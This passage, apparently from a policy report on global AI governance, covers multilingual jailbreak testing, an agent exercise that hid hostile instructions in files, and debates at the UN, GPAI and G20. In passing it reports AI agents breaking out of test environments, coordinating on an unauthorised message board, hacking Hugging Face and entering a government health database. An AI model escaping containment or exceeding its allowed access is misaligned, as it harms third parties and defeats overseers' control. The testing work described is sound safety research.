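The network has published three joint testing exercises. The second, released in 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards hold when the user doesn't write in English. Nine of the ten members carried it out, led by Singapore (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

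The organisers chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, and assembled about 700 English prompts from three existing collections. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Some were harmless, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything.

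Next, the institutes put the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. Singapore's institute ran both models in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the technical set-up changed the answers.

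A third AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and recorded whether the model being tested had refused. People at the participating institutes reviewed the answers in their assigned languages, using a guide that Singapore had written. Where the human and the AI judge disagreed, the human verdict counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's (the report does not identify which was which). Results in every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. Korea's institute looked at 127 jailbreaking prompts on which the Korean and English answers differed in substance. The attack worked only in Korean for 98 of them and only in English for the other 29.

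On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. A Kenyan hospital that picked a model on its English scores could easily end up with the wrong one.

The AI judge was least reliable when a model's answer included a warning but still helped the user. In one test, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The answer explained what the sample would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge rated it acceptable because it contained a warning, while the human reviewers rejected it because it helped with the test. Human and machine verdicts differed in 18.9% of the Japanese cases and 15% of the Telugu ones. A country that relied on automated scoring alone would therefore get a distorted picture of how models behave in its own language.

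Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative, since most languages had a single test run and few reviewers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, a smaller experiment from September 2026, reports similar gaps. An open-weight Llama model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The non-English prompts were machine-translated and a small AI model graded the answers, so the doubts about AI judges raised in the joint exercise apply here too.

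### Membership affects which languages are tested

The institutes picked languages that their own staff or contacts could speak. This is sensible, because testers need to understand the language they are testing, but it means that the network's membership partly determines which populations the results cover. The network's two multilingual safety exercises included neither Portuguese nor Indonesian, the national languages of Brazil and Indonesia, and none of South Africa's African languages.

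Even when the network covers a language, the people who assess it may be far from most of its speakers. Most Cantonese speakers live in southern China, but Canada's institute did the Cantonese work. It judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant to catch misuse no longer did so, including one that involved copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright has expired in Canada. The Canadian team urged the network to consider regional context when it designs future tests.

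The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. According to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Singapore's part ran in nine languages, including Hindi for the first time. The agents received openly malicious requests, harmless requests with a hidden hostile instruction in a file, and vague requests that they might handle carelessly. All the tools were simulated, so a failure could not send out real money or data.

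Human reviewers again checked the AI judges and disagreed with them in 15–41% of cases, depending on which model was judging, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who controls AI testing. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories of risk. No Indian institution took part in the Telugu or Hindi assessments. Adan and colleagues say this does not prove that the arrangement caused the errors. It does mean that some of the people most likely to notice the errors had no control over the scoring.

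### What Kenya does in the network

Kenya's institute assessed the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote that part of the report. For the third, it wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, covering phishing, impersonation and other fraud. Apart from the leaders, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Kenyan staff also helped to analyse the cybersecurity results and are named as co-authors of both reports.

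Membership therefore brought Kenyan concerns into the tests, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They went through the published reports and noted what each member had done:

| Kind of role | Exercises in which they ran models | Exercises in which they led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|
| Led at least one exercise or part of one | Britain and Singapore: three each; Japan and the United States: one each | Britain and Singapore: three each; Japan and the United States: one each |
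| Ran models but never led | Australia: two; the European Union, France and South Korea: one each | Australia and France: two each; South Korea: one; the European Union: none |
| No record of running models | None | Kenya: one; Canada: none |

Canada, a rich country with a strong research tradition, has no record of running models either, so national income can't fully explain the pattern. Canada and Kenya may both have agreed to specialise in languages, or the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully. But Canada could probably run such tests alone, while it is unclear whether Kenya could. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own framework, and no published document gives Kenya a right to run them again.

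This is a milder case of membership without much influence. Kenya has more influence than a country outside the network, and its role grew between the two exercises. A seat would therefore be worth having for India or Brazil, but they would also need to negotiate its terms.

### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a forum where governments and outside experts work on AI policy. India was a founding member, and Brazil joined later that year. At a summit in New Delhi in July 2024, members combined the partnership with the OECD's work on AI. China, Indonesia and South Africa were not members at the time.

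GPAI's council met in New Delhi again on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI summit. Ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired the meeting. According to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), the council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members and said it wanted to expand further "on the basis of shared values". That basis makes entry a political as well as a technical judgement. It would be an obvious obstacle for China, but there seems to be less reason for it to exclude Indonesia or South Africa, both democracies, if they wanted to join. GPAI does not require its members to have a testing institute.

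The council set priorities but made no binding commitments. On access, it backed live data on countries' AI computing capacity and investment, a study of AI in farming, and a policy toolkit that GPAI will develop with countries outside its membership. On risk, it wanted more analysis of AI agents, more open-source tools in the OECD's catalogue, and a contribution to India's Trusted AI Commons. It also wanted more companies to report under the Hiroshima framework and the reporting form to be easier to use.

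GPAI combines the two agendas more than the network does and gives two of the five countries an equal formal voice, but it has much less direct contact with the models. A Brazilian delegate can help decide what the policy toolkit covers, but will not learn through GPAI how a new model responds to attacks in Portuguese.

### How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

In 2023 the G7, then chaired by Japan, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Governments needed a way to see whether companies were following it, so the OECD opened a reporting system in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, protect their systems, inform the public, govern themselves and handle incidents. It also covers labelling AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers online,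 and companies can update them as their practices change.

The answers are public, so a regulator in South Africa can read them without the country belonging to GPAI or the G7. Before approving a purchase, the regulator can compare what two developers say about testing, or ask a supplier why it hasn't reported. This requires almost no resources, so the framework is one of the few parts of the risk agenda that a government with a small staff can use immediately.

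The framework's weakness is that companies describe their own work. The OECD does not run the models to check what companies write, and companies can decline to report. A developer might truthfully report that it tests in many languages but leave out how badly its model did in Telugu. The framework would be more useful if it included a question about results by language. India and Brazil could press for this through GPAI, especially since the companies that signed the New Delhi commitments promised better testing in neglected languages. However, the two countries would need their own testers to check the answers.

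### Are the entry conditions justified?

There are good reasons to keep a testing group small. A developer that lends an unreleased model to ten governments takes a bigger risk of theft or leaks than one that lends it to two. UK AISI reports that Canada's safety institute, in a paper for the network, argued for openness about methods in general but for withholding test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Officials who see such material may need security clearance. Skilled evaluators are also rare, and training new members leaves them less time for urgent tests.

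People in the excluded countries use the same models and may get weaker protection from them. They did not agree to the risks, and their governments cannot tell them how large the risks are. Admitting those governments would also help existing members, because an attack that fails in English may succeed in another language, and an attacker anywhere can use a translation tool.

Most of the network's published work does not require the secrecy that would justify a closed group. The multilingual exercise used models that anyone can download and prompts that are now public. The agent exercise used one open-weight model and one closed one, with simulated tools. Kenyan staff helped to analyse the records even in the cybersecurity part. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa could have contributed to this kind of testing without seeing an unreleased model or instructions for making a weapon.

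The network could limit tests of unreleased models and the most dangerous abilities to a small group, and open its work on languages, fraud and ordinary misuse to any government with competent staff. That might also let China's testers join, although its rivals might still refuse to admit them. But new members might stay in the outer group permanently, supplying translations for tests that others control.

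### What full participation would take

The work requires few staff. The multilingual report credits four people from Kenya, five from Japan and twelve from Singapore, which led the exercise. These figures don't show how much time each person spent, but they suggest that a country could contribute one language with a handful of trained people and might need a dozen or more to lead a strand. Reading the answers is a large part of the job. With about 700 prompts and two models, reviewers have about 1,400 answers to read in each language, and more work if two people check each one. The team would need native speakers, software engineers, people who know how to design a test, and specialists in fraud or cybersecurity.

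Computing power is a smaller obstacle to testing than it seems, at least for open models. The Llama experiment took about two hours on a consumer computer. Larger models need data-centre chips, but India's public pool has tens of thousands of GPUs, and a testing team would use a tiny fraction of them. Adan and colleagues also describe SAfriSenti, a South African project that evaluated language models on tweets in five southern African languages. The researchers had no dedicated funding and used university machines and some paid cloud services. They controlled the design, testing and publication, but depended on volunteers to label the data.

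Steady funding is harder to find. All twelve African projects in the study relied on grants, free credits or other temporary support. A public institute has to test each new model and each update, so it needs permanent salaries and its own computing budget. Kenya's institute has a standing team and a mandate lasting several years, but Adan and colleagues found no evidence of dedicated computing. France's institute advises evaluators who are short of money to start from the decision the test will inform, run a light test first and go deeper only if it finds something.

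Adan and colleagues also propose changing the terms of joint testing. Each participant should lead the testing for at least one category of harm, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models and computing. It should be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests it helped build. The network's leaders could grant most of this on their own, and access to open-weight models would hardly be an issue.

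They cannot grant access to an unreleased commercial model, because the model belongs to the developer. None of the twelve African projects had such access, so their findings arrived after companies had decided to release the models. Britain and the United States have agreements with leading developers to test models before release. India might obtain similar terms because its market is so large, and Brazil and Indonesia might too. South Africa would probably have to negotiate jointly with other countries.

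## The United Nations: a scientific panel, a global dialogue and money for capacity building

India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa can discuss AI at the United Nations without an invitation or a testing institute, because they belong to the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. Since 2024 the Assembly has created a panel of scientists to assess AI and a forum, the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss how to govern it. The Secretary-General has also proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity. All of this is voluntary. The Security Council is the UN body that can bind every member state, but when it discussed the dangers of frontier AI in September 2026, China was the only one of the five large developing economies with a seat.

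### From the Global Digital Compact to the 2025 resolution

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China led the second, on cooperation in capacity building. Both were largely about spreading the benefits of AI, which is much easier for UN members to agree on than limits on the models that American and Chinese companies build.

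That September, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised to create the panel and the dialogue. They needed almost another year to agree on how the two would work. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary published on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, notes that the Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* dates the resolution to August 2025 and the launch of the Dialogue to 25 September.

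The resolution covers only non-military uses of AI. The Dialogue's mandate includes both access to AI and control of its risks. Governments are to discuss gaps in capacity between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, human oversight and ways to make national rules compatible. The United Nations grouped these subjects into four themes for the first session, including one on divides between countries and one on safety.

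The resolution created the panel and the dialogue but not a fund. The UN took up financing for capacity building separately. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists a report by the Secretary-General on "innovative voluntary financing options" for this work among the steps the UN has taken since the Compact.

### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes an annual assessment of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It does not test models itself, and developers are not required to give it unpublished information.

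The Secretary-General proposed 40 members for the scientific panel after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them for three years. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members come from all five of the UN's regional groups and were selected through a process that covered 140 countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's membership is far more geographically varied than that of the network of testing institutes, which has only one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America.

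In February 2026 the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American objection might have stopped the Panel in a body that decides only by consensus, as the AI summits do. But the Panel started work without the support of the United States, the government best placed to help it. The Panel depends on what developers choose to disclose, and most of the leading developers are American.

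The Panel's members wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, according to Tanner and colleagues. It finds that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. It also documents links between chatbots that flatter users and severe harm to mental health. The Panel's central difficulty is that governments need evidence before they act, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

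The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared these would politicise the evidence. This probably protects the Panel from governments that would otherwise dispute its science to avoid its advice. But a ministry with few specialists that learns of a danger from the report still has to work out which of several possible rules would reduce it.

Shorter briefs on single subjects may be more useful to such a ministry. The Panel had published one on AI agents by the time the Assembly opened in September 2026. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, summarises the case described in that brief. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Further briefs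 will cover the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work.

Song Haitao, a Panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, presented the Panel's work on governance and reliability in Geneva. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports that he said countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity for technical evaluation, security audits and standard-setting, and that the rise of agents has widened the gap. He proposed open-source AI, which countries can adapt to local needs, though this does not give them the evaluators they lack.

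### What the first Global Dialogue covered

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk! puts attendance at more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts it at more than 3,000, with over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Even 163 is almost twice the number of countries that signed the New Delhi declaration.

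The ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia who chaired the process had spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, who sent in over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most of the others put safety first. This is some of the clearest evidence that capacity building and safety have different supporters, although the ranking treats governments as a single group and most governments at the UN come from developing countries. These governments may still consider safety important, since a government that cannot yet run an evaluation has good reason to ask for the means before it discusses the results.

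Speakers wanted access to AI to mean more than the right to use products made elsewhere. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account by the UN's telecommunications agency, describes calls for long-term investment in education, research, institutions and local innovation. Lacina Koné, who heads an alliance for digital development in Africa, told the meeting that people want better jobs, health care and schools more than they want better AI. Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries. In their summary of the meeting, the co-chairs also stressed the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI.

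Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research group in Goa, linked AI divides to risk when she described the lack of oversight capacity as one of the least-discussed divides. ITU reports that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. All three are part of the risk agenda, but at the Dialogue they came up under the heading of divides between countries. A government can therefore ask for this help as development assistance without joining a debate about whether frontier AI should slow down.

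The discussion of safety was more general. Panellists wanted safeguards throughout a system's life, not only during training, and shared standards to connect different national approaches. G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, a set of notes by an attendee, records that several leaders, including the Irish president, warned that companies were moving towards AI that improves itself with less and less human control. They argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

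Little of this reached the conclusions. As UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises them, the co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas:

- AI can do much for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
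- Human rights, and the protection of children above all, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

The discussion of risk here is mostly about human rights and child safety, and the four points contain no threshold, test or limit for frontier models. EJIL: Talk! reached a similar view from the delegations' statements. Many delegations called for some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security. They also disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention them, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. The recurring theme was universal access to the technology and the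 ability to set conditions on it, which EJIL: Talk! considers the subject most likely to produce commitments.

All 193 member states could attend the Dialogue, so none of the five countries was excluded, but limited resources were still an obstacle. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital-law organisation in Nairobi, pointed out that discussions of AI governance are disproportionately concentrated in Geneva, where a small government may have only a few diplomats to cover every UN agency. The United States sent a working-level delegate, an adviser at the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

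### What the second session has to produce

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the co-chairs must lead talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Because member states themselves must agree to these understandings, the task is harder than that of the first co-chairs, who could write a summary on their own authority and record that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance.

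This gives developing countries some bargaining power, since they are the majority and would not support an understanding that ignored capacity building. The need for agreement also allows the United States and China to keep out anything specific about frontier models. The Dialogue may end after its next session, because its present mandate provides for only one more, while the Panel's mandate runs for three years.

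### Money for capacity building

The $3 billion fund that Guterres called for in New Delhi is meant to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Contributions from states and companies would be voluntary, as the title of his financing report indicates.

A $3 billion fund would be more than seven times the $400 million behind Current AI, the public-interest venture that came out of the Paris summit, but less than 3% of what one Indian company, Reliance Industries, pledged to spend on AI over seven years. If an advanced AI chip costs about $30,000, the entire fund would buy 100,000 of them, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. India's 2026 target for its own public pool is also 100,000 chips, or about 0.6% of the world's AI computing capacity. Split evenly among a hundred countries, the fund would provide $30 million to each.

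A sum of that size cannot close the gap in compute, but it could pay for a lot of training, local data and testing. A team of a dozen evaluators costs far less than $30 million a year in any of the five countries. The fund would therefore probably do most good by leaving large data centres to private investors and development banks, and spending its money on the people and datasets they neglect.

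The fund has supporters, but there is little sign of money for it. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo backed the fund before the General Assembly in September 2026. Its round-up of that week's speeches and initiatives includes no government pledge to the fund. The four areas of agreement from Geneva include a call for "sustained investment" but no amount. South Centre's statement to the Geneva meeting, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), asked for two things that are missing, financing behind the commitments and measurable progress.

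The most likely donors also have reasons to spend their money elsewhere. The American programmes that Kratsios described in New Delhi finance purchases of American technology, so the money also supports American suppliers. China gains influence and users when its companies release open-weight models. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed meeting at which participants suggested that these releases had done more for capacity building than China's diplomatic commitments had. A UN fund would let recipients choose their suppliers, which makes it more valuable to Indonesia or South Africa but less attractive to a government that wants to sell or give away its own country's systems.

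Civil society groups worry about what the money would buy. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, they asked governments to define capacity to include institutions and human rights expertise as well as technical skill. Computing power and surveillance software add to a state's technical capacity, but they may make its citizens less safe if it has no independent regulator.

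### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The Security Council has 15 members and is responsible for international peace and security. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) traces the Council's interest in AI to a British-led meeting in July 2023, followed by a US-led one in December 2024. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France held the Council's rotating presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting.

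France first had to explain why AI was the Council's business. It argued that AI gives many more people expert knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends. If so, AI bears on threats the Council already deals with. Events that summer helped France's case, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

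Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Council as outside speakers. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports several of their proposals. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he called for governments to license frontier AI. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators could warn each other of new threats. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems that let states evaluate frontier models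 and verify compliance.

Altman also told the Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. The effect of the arrangements that he and the others proposed would depend largely on who joined them. A warning channel that included only countries with a testing institute would leave out hospitals and power companies in most of the world.

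The governments' positions below are taken from Jahangir and Hendrix, from the Center on International Cooperation, and from 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

| Country | On the risks of frontier AI | On international rules |
|---|---|---|
| France | AI should develop no faster than people's ability to understand and control its risks | States should write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism |
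| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause | Dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" |
| China | Development and security deserve equal weight | Countries should work together more closely |
| Britain | The full benefits will come only once regulation is in place | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and that companies are transparent |
| Russia | Humans must keep control of AI | Each state decides on its own controls; talks should be between governments and by consensus |
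| Pakistan | Calls to pace frontier AI deserve to be taken seriously | Pacing must not let a few countries or companies control access |

The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes the main split as between the United States, which rejected international controls, and China, which called for shared governance. But China's support was general, and published accounts of its speech report no commitment to outside testing of Chinese developers. China also risks little by calling for cooperation while the United States is certain to refuse. Russia supported human control in principle but wanted each government to decide what it meant, which would leave international rules with little effect.

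The most original contribution came from Pakistan, an elected member of the Council. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he also raised the risks of misinformation and cyberattacks, welcomed the Global Dialogue and backed China's initiative for cooperation on AI. His worry about gatekeeping is reasonable. If governments agreed to ban training models above a certain capability level, companies already at that level would keep their best systems and their customers, while a later entrant from Pakistan or Brazil would face rules that the leaders never had to meet. Slower development of the most capable models could also help latecomers by giving them time to train evaluators and catch up. The result depends on whether the limit applies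 first to the leading companies and whether other countries can use existing models.

### What India and others asked for that week

India had no seat on the Council in 2026, so it spoke elsewhere. On 22 September, the day before the Council met, its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, warned that AI must not create new divides. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reports that he urged countries of the Global South to use their existing platforms to keep their concerns from being sidelined. Finland and Norway had just launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

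In the General Assembly's annual debate, Jaishankar defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and plans for using them. That right is hard to reconcile with India's wish for a say in international rules, because any rule strict enough to restrain an American frontier developer would also bind an Indian company that reached the same level. India has not had to choose between the two, because no such rule is close to adoption.

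South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, and tied this to the continent's critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo made the same connection with cobalt. Minerals give some African states bargaining power that they lack in software, but only if buyers have few other sources.

Developing countries took different positions on risk. Nigeria's vice president told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president opposed regulating in advance. Barbados wanted rules that every state had been given a chance to shape, and Türkiye called for a UN convention. Most of the speakers from outside the rich countries shared a demand for inclusion, which is compatible with almost any view of how dangerous AI is.

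The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements, up from just five statements four years earlier.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The next day he spoke about autonomous weapons at a Security Council debate on AI and drones, telling ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

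The call went further than anything agreed at the Geneva meeting, because independent oversight implies that somebody outside a company, and perhaps outside its home government, checks what the company does. No UN body has that power over AI now. Guterres has little time to pursue the idea, since his term ends on 31 December 2026 and his successor will inherit the deadline. His successor could take it up at the second Dialogue in May and the review of the Compact in September, both of which fall before the deadline. A political statement of principles by November 2027 seems possible, but a working inspectorate does not, given that the members took eleven months to agree on the terms of a panel that makes no recommendations.

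### Does universal membership make the UN too slow and too weak?

The Dialogue held its first session twenty-two months after the Compact was adopted. If the Panel is right about how fast AI agents are improving, the length of the tasks they can complete doubled three to five times in that period. The session produced a summary with no obligations. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that the process's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that all participants will accept.

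The UN's defenders reply that rules need legitimacy to last, and that smaller groups cannot provide it. The UN can also leave the drafting to others. One participant in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies, like an orchestra's conductor, without writing new frameworks. For instance, the institutes could work out how to report an incident, and the Assembly could offer the method to everyone. Even the arrangement on AI incidents that the United States and China reached in September would be more useful if other countries received the warnings.

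Chesterman gives another reason to have a forum in place. Major changes in international institutions have usually followed a crisis, as the UN followed the Second World War, and have only sometimes come quickly without one. Chesterman contrasts the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which came quickly, with climate change, where action remains difficult despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. If a serious AI accident suddenly made governments willing to act, an existing panel and an agreed meeting would save them months.

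The UN's scientific work has been quick. The Panel finished its report in three months and described the July attack on Hugging Face by September. The delay comes from governments. Training programmes, incident definitions and safety standards are still useful if they arrive a year late. But the critics are right that a forum of 193 states is the wrong body to decide whether a company may release a dangerous model next month, because a late decision would be useless.

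American opposition is a separate problem from size, because even small bodies such as the G7 and the Security Council would struggle to restrain American developers against the American government's wishes.

### Is the Security Council the right place?

The Security Council avoids some of the difficulties of universal membership, but at any time 178 of the UN's 193 members have no vote in it. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States have permanent seats, and each can veto a resolution. A commentary by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observed after the Council's 2025 debate on AI that this permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. China therefore has a permanent seat and a veto, while India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have to win election to two-year terms.

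Developing countries are arguably better represented on the Security Council than this suggests. Seven of the ten elected seats go to Africa, the Asia-Pacific region, and Latin America and the Caribbean. A resolution needs nine votes, so it fails if those seven members all withhold support, even if every permanent member backs it. Pakistan's speech shows that an elected member can also argue for access in a debate about danger. However, these members can block a text more easily than they can shape one, and they rarely vote together when a permanent member is pressing each of them separately.

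The Council will probably impose very little. Both AI superpowers hold a veto, so it cannot bind either of them against its will. This protects developing countries from rules they had no part in writing, but leaves the Council unable to restrain a reckless American or Chinese developer on their behalf.

The Security Council is most likely to act when the United States and China both want it to, but the objection to its acting is also strongest in those cases. In 2004 it adopted resolution 1540, which required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Many governments accepted the aim but disliked having a body of 15 legislate for all of them. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could be adopted in the same way. The United States and China already have the means to do most of what it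 would require. A country without trained inspectors would need help to meet its new legal duty, and the fund that might pay for that help depends on voluntary contributions.

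## BRICS and the G20: what large developing economies do when they hold the chair

Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa chaired the G20 in turn from 2022 to 2025. Brazil also chaired BRICS in 2025, and India followed in 2026. Neither group has a permanent secretariat, so the chair picks the subjects, calls the meetings and writes the first draft of the declaration. Every member must agree to the final text. The G20 includes the United States and its main allies, which limits what the group can demand of American companies. BRICS has no Western member, but China and Russia must agree to its declarations.

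These governments made increasingly detailed requests for access to AI when they chaired BRICS and the G20. They also wrote a good deal about risk, mostly misuse, bias, lost jobs and dependence on foreign companies, but very little about testing frontier models.

### Three G20 declarations

The G20 leaders met in New Delhi in September 2023, two months before the Bletchley Park summit. In a short passage on AI in their declaration, they promised to share its benefits fairly and reduce its risks. The passage lists issues governments must address, including human rights, transparency, safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. The leaders also committed to a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach". They offered no chips, models or money. India put more effort into digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange, and planned an online repository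 where other countries could find them. India used the same method at its AI summit in 2026.

Brazil kept most of this language at the Rio de Janeiro summit in November 2024 and added to it. The leaders recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation, alongside other forums, and called for help building capacity in developing countries. They also discussed AI's effect on work and digital platforms' role in spreading disinformation. The American delegation, then under President Biden, accepted the reference to the UN. Lula could not get a similar reference into the AI summit declaration fifteen months later, when India wanted the Trump administration, among other governments, to sign.

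As G20 chair, South Africa set up a separate task force on AI, data governance and innovation. The Johannesburg summit in November 2025 produced the G20's most detailed plan for access to AI. Its declaration supported an AI for Africa initiative, a voluntary scheme to provide the continent with more computing power, trained people and representative data. South Africa also worked with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, on a facility to help governments write technology policy. The United States, which has most of the world's computing power, boycotted the summit and objected to any declaration, but the other leaders adopted one on the first day.

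| G20 declaration | New on access | New on risk | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi, 2023 | Fair sharing of benefits | A list of principles, including safety and human oversight | India's repository of digital public systems |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | Capacity building for developing countries; a role for the UN | AI's effects on work; disinformation on platforms | Brazil took the same themes to BRICS in 2025 |
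| Johannesburg, 2025 | AI for Africa; help with writing policy | Little beyond the earlier principles | The United States took the chair and did not invite South Africa |

The passages on risk barely developed in these two years, although AI systems went from answering questions to carrying out long tasks by themselves. None of the three declarations calls for developers to test models before release or for governments to report incidents. The rich members share responsibility for this with the chairs, since they also signed the first two texts. They were already arranging tests through the AI summits and the network of institutes, so they had little need to raise the subject in the G20. India, Brazil and South Africa had no part in the testing agreements, and the G20 would have been a good place for them to ask for one.

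At the G20 summit in Johannesburg, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact against the misuse of AI. He wanted human oversight, safety built in from the design stage, and bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. The declaration from the AI summit he hosted in New Delhi three months later contains no such bans.

### The American year and South Africa's absence

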